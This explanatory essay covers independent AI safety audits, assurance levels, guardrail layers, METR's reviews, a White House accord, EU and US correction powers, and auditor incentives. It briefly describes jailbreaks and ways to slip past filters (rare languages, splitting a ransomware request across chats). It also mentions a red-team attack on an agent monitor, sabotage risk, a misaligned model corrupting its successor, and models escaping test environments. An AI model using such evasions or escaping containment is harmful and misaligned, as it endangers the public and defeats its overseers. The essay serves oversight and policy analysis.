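# Independent AI Safety Audits: Commissioning, Publication, Incident Drills and the Right to Modify a Failed Model

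## What is an independent AI safety audit?

In an independent AI safety audit, also called a third-party audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. The developer is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The criteria can come from the developer's own safety policy, regulations or industry practice.

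One argument for such audits is that AI companies keep some safety information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Customers, insurers and governments must then take the company's word or rely on somebody who has permission to see the unpublished material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers have a conflict of interest, because the company that wants to release a system quickly also judges whether the system is too risky to release.

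Under the proposal, auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Several of the 48 authors work at organisations that carry out external assessments, so some of the people arguing for more auditing would be doing it.

### Audits and the checks that resemble them

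An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, carries out many evaluations. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, includes a 22 September 2026 summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An auditor may well use evaluations, but an outsider cannot tell from test results alone whether the developer followed its own rules when it decided to release the model.

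In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such exercises are good at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at showing that none exist, because the result depends on the attackers' skill.

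A certification is a statement that an organisation meets a fixed standard. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose ISO and SOC 2 security certifications on their websites. SOC 2 concerns the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data, so a developer could fully meet that standard and still sell a model that writes malicious software on request.

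Internal audit is done by a team within the company that reports directly to the board. Most listed companies and banks have one. At an AI developer, the team might check whether the company's logs record every use of an unreleased model. Gomez and colleagues expect such a team to see more than most outsiders could, and to do so more continuously. But it is less independent than an outside auditor, and Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit alone can give outsiders credible assurance.

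METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is an example of an audit proper, because an outsider tested a company's claim about its own safety and published a verdict. METR examined Anthropic's argument and the evidence for it, including material that the public did not see. It found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, found a few problems in the reasoning, and judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

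### One request, five guardrails

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop harmful model behaviour. Developers layer several, and following a single request is the easiest way to see what each one does. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a program that will lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom.

An input filter usually checks the request first. The filter is a classifier, often a smaller model, that scores text for signs of a forbidden subject and blocks anything above a set threshold. It can miss a disguised request, for example if the customer writes in a rarely used language, or leaves out the hospital and asks for a file encryption tool. Staff can also unintentionally weaken the filter by raising the threshold after complaints about false alarms.

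If the request passes, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse such requests. Refusal is a learned tendency and has exceptions. A role-play or a false claim to be a security tester, known as a "jailbreak", may get an answer where the plain request would not. Gomez and colleagues point out that refusals and classifiers both miss some cases, at rates that can be measured, and that assurance about them weakens as attackers develop new techniques.

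An output filter then scans the draft answer before the customer sees it. A complete ransom program is fairly easy to recognise, but one function out of ten is harder because it could also appear in ordinary backup software.

Monitoring works over a longer period. Automated tools, and sometimes staff, search the logs for patterns across conversations and may connect ten requests that looked harmless individually. However, they can only find what the logs contain, and the alert may come after the customer already has the program. The developer's last step is to suspend or restrict the account, which stops the customer until they open another one.

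If the program gets through, the developer has an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, or in which a guardrail failed in use. Under this definition, it counts as an incident even if the customer never runs the program.

An auditor who only sends requests to the finished product can see that a request failed but not which layer stopped it. A model that would fulfill the request may look safe behind a good filter until somebody changes the filter. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors switch the filters on and off even in the most basic audit.

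### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary greatly in depth, so a reader who sees only the word "audit" cannot tell how much to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, black-box access means that an auditor can send requests to a model and see its answers. White-box access means that the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers learned in training. Grey-box access is in between. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

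| Level | Duration | Access (each level adds to the one before) | Main methods | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of the model; chains of thought; filters on or off; some internal documents and written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
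| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations; targeted red-teaming; comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
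| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; training data and weights; short-notice inspections of buildings | Several teams working independently; physical testing of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor can detect dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not capabilities that only skilled prompting would bring out, practices that differ from the paperwork, undisclosed training runs, or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit.

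At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on evidence gathered directly and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can expose negligence, or a company that has selected its most flattering test results. Problems in systems the auditor did not sample will still go unnoticed. An AAL-3 auditor can detect undisclosed training and gradual changes in a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

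So the two lower levels are suited to finding mistakes, but they offer limited reassurance to a reader who suspects the developer of lying. The authors still recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One reason is that they expect an AAL-2 audit to cost around $1 million or more, and the two highest levels to cost several million dollars a year. Another is that they consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both assume that significant investment begins soon.

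### Why an audit of one model can mislead

An audit can be correct about everything it examined and still give the reader a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor or the reader treats a part as the whole.

The simplest way to make the error is to overlook the developer's other models. A developer may run unreleased research models, preview versions for business partners, variants adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may find the public chatbot well controlled while the real danger is in one of these.

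An audit's findings can also become outdated when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. If the developer gives the chatbot a new tool, loosens a filter, or sends some users' requests to a different model, last month's findings may no longer apply. Sometimes the auditor has tested a trial configuration that never matched the public one.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. The customer who wanted to attack the hospital might get each piece of the program from a different chat, where each answer is harmless on its own. A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently inside an agent, a system that carries out a long series of actions with little supervision. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk from a worrying model low. Tests of the model alone would underestimate the risk in the first two cases and overestimate it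 in the third.

Theft is another risk, since a company may store its model weights carelessly even if it guards its public service closely. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without filters, monitoring or the threat of a suspended account.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer uses the model internally, such as a misaligned model trying to corrupt its successor. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has an interest in the matter because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, one that works inside developers. But the argument doesn't depend on its endorsement, because evaluators can't find problems in a system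 they haven't seen.

### How METR's role changed

METR, now one of the best-known outside assessors, once rejected the title of auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement posted no later than November 2024, METR wrote that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Its staff had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what they found, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect a release. For GPT-4, they could not train the model further for their tests and never had the final version that OpenAI released.

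METR can now publish, and it has published findings that a company would not have chosen. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with the help of non-public material and later revised its review. The revised text, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, states that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its conclusion. (A poorly supported conclusion may of course still be true.)

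METR has also moved from assessing single models towards assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. This seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the assessment went well beyond one released product but its window was a single month.

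In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. More access has not always meant more disclosure. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR had the right to disclose that it had done so.

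METR still describes its work as evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments. But its reviews of company reports have much of what the GPT-4 pilot lacked: a company's claim to test, non-public evidence, and a published verdict. There are few settled criteria for such reviews, and Brundage and colleagues described standards for this kind of work as nascent at the start of 2026.

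### From commissioning to repair

An audit begins when somebody commissions it. In the United States, commissioning one has depended heavily on the developer's consent. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The auditors examine the company's models, records and decisions, then publish what their agreement allows.

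No audit removes the risk of an incident, so the developer also needs to rehearse its response. It can run a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds, or a drill on running systems. When a guardrail fails, someone has to repair it, perhaps by tightening a filter, retraining the model, or returning to an earlier version (a rollback). Someone then has to check that the repair worked and broke nothing else, and if the auditor made the repair, it would be checking its own work.

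Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, including the model's version and safety settings, and that those conclusions lapse when the conditions no longer hold. A developer that retrains a model after an incident could not then rely on the favourable audit of the old one.

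## Which rules require audits, and who can order a model corrected?

Few binding rules in force in December 2026 require an AI developer to hire an outside safety auditor. Six American companies have promised the White House to hire one, but the promise is voluntary. California and New York mostly require developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. In the European Union, companies that signed a code of practice must bring in external evaluators, with two exceptions.

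Governments have somewhat more power to force a change once a model has gone wrong. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. US agencies have made companies delete models and update car software, but they did so under laws written for consumer protection and vehicle safety. Auditors have none of these powers, and whether they should is disputed.

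### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the two-page accord calls for. The company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and any tendency to break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff correct the problems they find. An independent external auditor or evaluator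 should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

The part of the accord about breaking into systems followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had escaped test environments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the recommended practices. Using an external auditor is probably a larger change for most of them, although Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside assessors.

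The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

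The auditor's contract comes a month before the standards, so a newly hired auditor may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. The December deadline also covers only the hiring, so a company that signs a contract on December 31 has met it even if the auditor doesn't start work until the summer. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What the accord leaves undefined

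The accord does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team access to its logs, staff and unreleased models for several months, while another might pay a firm that had helped design its controls to check a few of those controls. A brief AAL-1 audit and a multi-year AAL-3 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define them, would both satisfy the accord.

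Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The same applies to the Federal News Network commentary. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. But anyone can see the gap by reading the accord.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. In September the companies promised an "auditor or evaluator" who would assess whether their controls worked. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement of 3 December in which they agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These tasks differ, because an auditor could monitor a model's behaviour for a year without asking whether the company followed its own rules when it released the model. OpenAI could plausibly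 argue that the agreements it signed in November with four outside assessors already meet the deadline, and Anthropic could argue the same about METR. We don't know whether the task force would accept either argument.

The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could build on AIUC-1, a framework for AI audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025. Desai reports that AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 security examination, and that AIUC-1 includes new technical tests every quarter. But those tests are for AI agents, so they would reveal little about, for example, an unreleased model that a developer uses in its own research.

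The company also decides whether to publish the audit report. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the company has no duty to show the report to anyone else. It may well publish favourable reports and withhold unfavourable ones.

There is also no penalty for a missed date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might still be able to act, because existing law lets it pursue companies that deceive the public. It has brought many cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises, and it could try the same against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent safety auditor. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump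 unveils AI task force* that the FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force, so the agency would at least know about the promise. But its case would be much weaker against a company that openly admitted it was late.

One reasonable argument for starting with a voluntary agreement is that the methods for auditing frontier AI are young, and a detailed statute could lock in poor ones. The accord acknowledges that legislators might later turn its measures into law. The drawback is that a company can withdraw when an audit goes badly, which is when the public would most need the result.

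### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

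The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess these risks and to judge whether its protections work. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 requires these disclosures but does not require an audit, so a company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

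A company must also follow the framework it has published. If a developer writes that an outside body will test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A disclosure law can therefore create an enforceable duty, but only to do what the company has committed to, and a cautious lawyer may advise it to commit to very little. The penalty is also modest, since Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost at least $1 million.

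In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and they did so in early 2026. The amended act drops that ban and closely follows SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes an account of how they use third parties.

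The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 no developer yet has to comply. It creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office may in time make disclosure more demanding, because its staff will work on little else. But like SB 53, the act does not require a developer to hire an auditor. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents. (New York City does require outside bias audits of automated hiring tools, under a separate law that has nothing to do with frontier safety.)

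Illinois has gone further than either by requiring an audit of AI developers in its AI safety statute, though Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the profession the statute describes does not exist. If there are too few qualified auditors, developers will either miss the requirement or hire whoever is available, and a weak but legally required audit might reassure people more than it should. But firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone has to hire them. Likewise, the number of accountants grew greatly after governments required companies to publish audited accounts.

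### External evaluation under the EU code

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But Article 55 does not require developers to use an outside evaluator.

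That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

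Under the safety chapter, signatories must test the model for systemic risks themselves and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test it. The code is more specific than the White House accord about who qualifies. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must agree to protect confidential information, but the code does not require a licence or accreditation.

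The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. The developer must show, among other things, that the newer model has no materially different risk scenarios and scores no higher on simple tests of the relevant capabilities. This spares the developer from repeating a long evaluation for a minor update, but it relies on the developer's own comparison, and the simple tests might miss a change that an outside evaluator would have found.

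The second exception applies when the company has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This deals with the shortage that Bramwell describes in Illinois, but a company could set unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications, and release the model without an outside evaluation.

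Each signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on its model, including any available reports from external evaluators. If the company used either exception and had no external evaluators, the report must explain why, and the AI Office can dispute the explanation. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

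The code requires more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it mainly requires an evaluation of the model. An external evaluator could comply fully with the code without interviewing the staff who approved the release or checking whether they followed the company's policy. The code also calls for signatories to give outside researchers access to models after release, and to have independent parties review their security if they cannot otherwise show that it is adequate. Together these measures come closer to an audit, but no single outsider has to judge the company as a whole.

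### Proposals in Congress

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Developers can decline to take part.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, also included independent verification. It lists Representative Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress have put forward since then, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

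The federal proposals differ mainly in how much a developer would have to do before a release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

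A government evaluator is independent of the developer but is not quite a third-party auditor, because it can act on its own findings. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can report it to the company's board and perhaps to the public, while officials under any of these proposals could stop the model. The European Commission already has such a power.

### Corrections under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the power to order a model corrected among several articles. The dates from which they apply are easy to confuse because legislators changed some of them in 2026.

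Article 20 puts the first duty on the developer (the "provider" in the Act) of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A developer that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes a system out of use after customers have it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

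Article 20 was due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify its technology laws, postponed it along with the other duties for high-risk systems. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, the national authorities that check products on sale (market surveillance authorities) must evaluate any AI system they have good reason to think presents a risk. If an authority finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and other EU countries and the Commission can object.

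This article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the authority can order a correction only if the Act has been breached, and most duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. For now, it can act against breaches of the Act's outright bans, such as the ban on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, and of the transparency duties already in force. However, if one company makes both a chatbot and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the chatbot.

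Articles 92 and 93 matter most for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because both articles cover general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including the source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Unlike METR in its early pilots, these experts would have the backing of a regulator that can fine a developer for refusing access.

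Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before requesting any measure, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

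A developer that ignores such a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. A recall would work much better for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The Commission could order the developer to take down the files, but thousands of copies might remain on other people's computers.

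### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the FTC has made companies destroy models. Its power to do this comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, sometimes combined with a more specific law.

In January 2021, the agency announced its case against Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. It alleged that Everalbum had misled users about whether they could choose to have facial recognition applied to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had also used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had left, the facial data it had collected without clear consent, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos. It also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury.

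WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, reached a similar settlement in 2022. The government alleged that its Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission, violating the US children's online privacy law. WW paid $1.5 million, deleted the data, and had to destroy any algorithms derived from it.

In both cases the fault lay in how the company had obtained its data, regardless of how well the models worked. The FTC's case against Rite Aid in December 2023 was closer to a safety failure. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, after which staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any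 algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. The settlement also required an independent assessor to examine Rite Aid's information security programme, so the regulator imposed a kind of audit, but of data security rather than of a model.

These cases show that a US agency can get a company to give up a model, but all three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that fought back. In 2019 the FTC did order Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete data and any algorithms derived from it without a settlement, but that company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint. The models in the three settlements also cost little compared with a frontier model, and a developer that had spent a billion dollars on training would have a strong reason to go to court. Deletion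 makes sense if a company should never have had the model, but it is too drastic for a chatbot that only needs a better filter.

### Recalls of vehicle software

US vehicle-safety law is a closer comparison, because it aims to get a faulty product repaired while people keep using it. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including one in software, must inform the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the vehicles' owners, and provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can investigate and, after giving the company a chance to respond, order a recall, which the company can challenge in court. Manufacturers usually start the recall themselves, often after NHTSA has begun to ask questions.

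Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 is the best-known example involving automated driving. NHTSA had investigated crashes in which drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did not pay enough attention to the road. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars. It sent them a software update that added more warnings and driver checks, so most owners did not need to visit a garage.

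In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Cars that already had it were still crashing, and the agency's own first tests had raised concerns. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had delivered the repair to millions of cars within weeks, but the regulator still could not assume that it had solved the problem.

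I think this is the most useful precedent for AI models because Tesla wrote the software fix and NHTSA separately checked what happened on the road. NHTSA could do this partly because crashes are visible and manufacturers must report many of them. When a chatbot gives a criminal working code, there is no visible evidence like a crash, and often only the developer has the logs.

### Who decides, who repairs and who checks

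| Power | Who decides | Who carries out the fix | Who checks it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The developer | The developer | The developer; authorities must hear about systems that present a risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national market surveillance authority | The developer or another company responsible for the system | The same authority | Applies, but most high-risk duties have not started |
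| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | The European Commission | The developer | The Commission, which can appoint independent experts | Applies |
| FTC deletion order | The FTC, usually through a settlement with the company | The company | The company swears that it has complied; the FTC can investigate | Available where a company has broken consumer protection law |
| Vehicle recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if it orders a recall | The manufacturer | NHTSA, using the manufacturer's reports and its own tests | Applies to vehicles and their equipment |

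In every case in the table, the company carries out the fix rather than the regulator, probably because the company knows the product best and should remain responsible for it. The methods for checking the fix vary much more. A sworn statement may be enough when the order is to delete something, since an executive would know whether the files were destroyed. A statement that a model had been retrained to refuse dangerous requests would be much less reliable, because the developer might sincerely but wrongly believe that the training had worked.

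If the chatbot in the earlier example had given the customer a program to lock a hospital's files, the European Commission could evaluate the model. It could request better protections or a withdrawal if it found a serious systemic risk. In California, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own published framework, but SB 53 doesn't authorize anyone to order retraining. The FTC could act only if it found an unfair or deceptive practice, such as an advertisement claiming that the model always refused such requests. An auditor hired under the White House accord could tell the board committee that the filter had failed, but the developer would decide whether to change the filter, retrain the model, or do nothing.

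## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, and the White House accord leaves AI developers free to do the same. The auditor is supposed to report the truth, but it also wants to be rehired next year, and an embarrassing report makes that less likely.

An auditor can be lenient without lying. It could test a chatbot's input filter only in English, agree to leave an unreleased model out of the audit, or describe a serious failure as an area for improvement. Outsiders would struggle to tell these choices from honest judgements.

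Credit ratings provide some evidence that the conflict matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

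### When leniency pays

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the incentive works. An auditor that cares only about money gains from leniency when:

(rise in renewal chance) × (value of future contracts) > (chance of detection) × (loss if detected)

Suppose the auditor finds a weak guardrail. Its contract has a 50% chance of renewal if it writes an honest report and a 90% chance if it writes a lenient one. If future contracts are worth $2 million, leniency raises the auditor's expected income by 40% of that, or $800,000. If getting caught would cost the auditor $5 million in lost clients and fines, the chance of getting caught must be above 16% to deter it, because at 16% the expected loss only equals the expected gain.

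Other business with the same client gives the auditor a much stronger incentive to be lenient. If the auditor also expects $11 million from consulting for the developer, and would lose that work along with the audit, leniency is worth 40% of $13 million, or $5.2 million. Even certain detection would then not be enough to deter it.

If a public body chooses the auditor by lot, a lenient report no longer improves the auditor's chance of getting the next contract. The left-hand side is then zero, so any real chance of detection makes leniency not worth the risk. The model leaves out bribes, job offers and friendships, which a lottery would not prevent. It also leaves out conscience. Many auditors would report honestly even if it reduced their income, but in an ordinary market they would gradually lose clients to those who wouldn't.

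### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues tested randomly assigning pollution auditors to plants, along with other reforms, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

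Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit reports under the old system were unreliable, even though it had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

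The researchers randomised a provisional list of 633 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. This left 473 plants, of which 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the cost of the measurements and a small profit.
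- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

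Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The figures were worse for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit and the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, while the backchecks placed only 19% there.

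The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, while the backchecks placed 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result, since the same firms reported more honestly under the new incentives.

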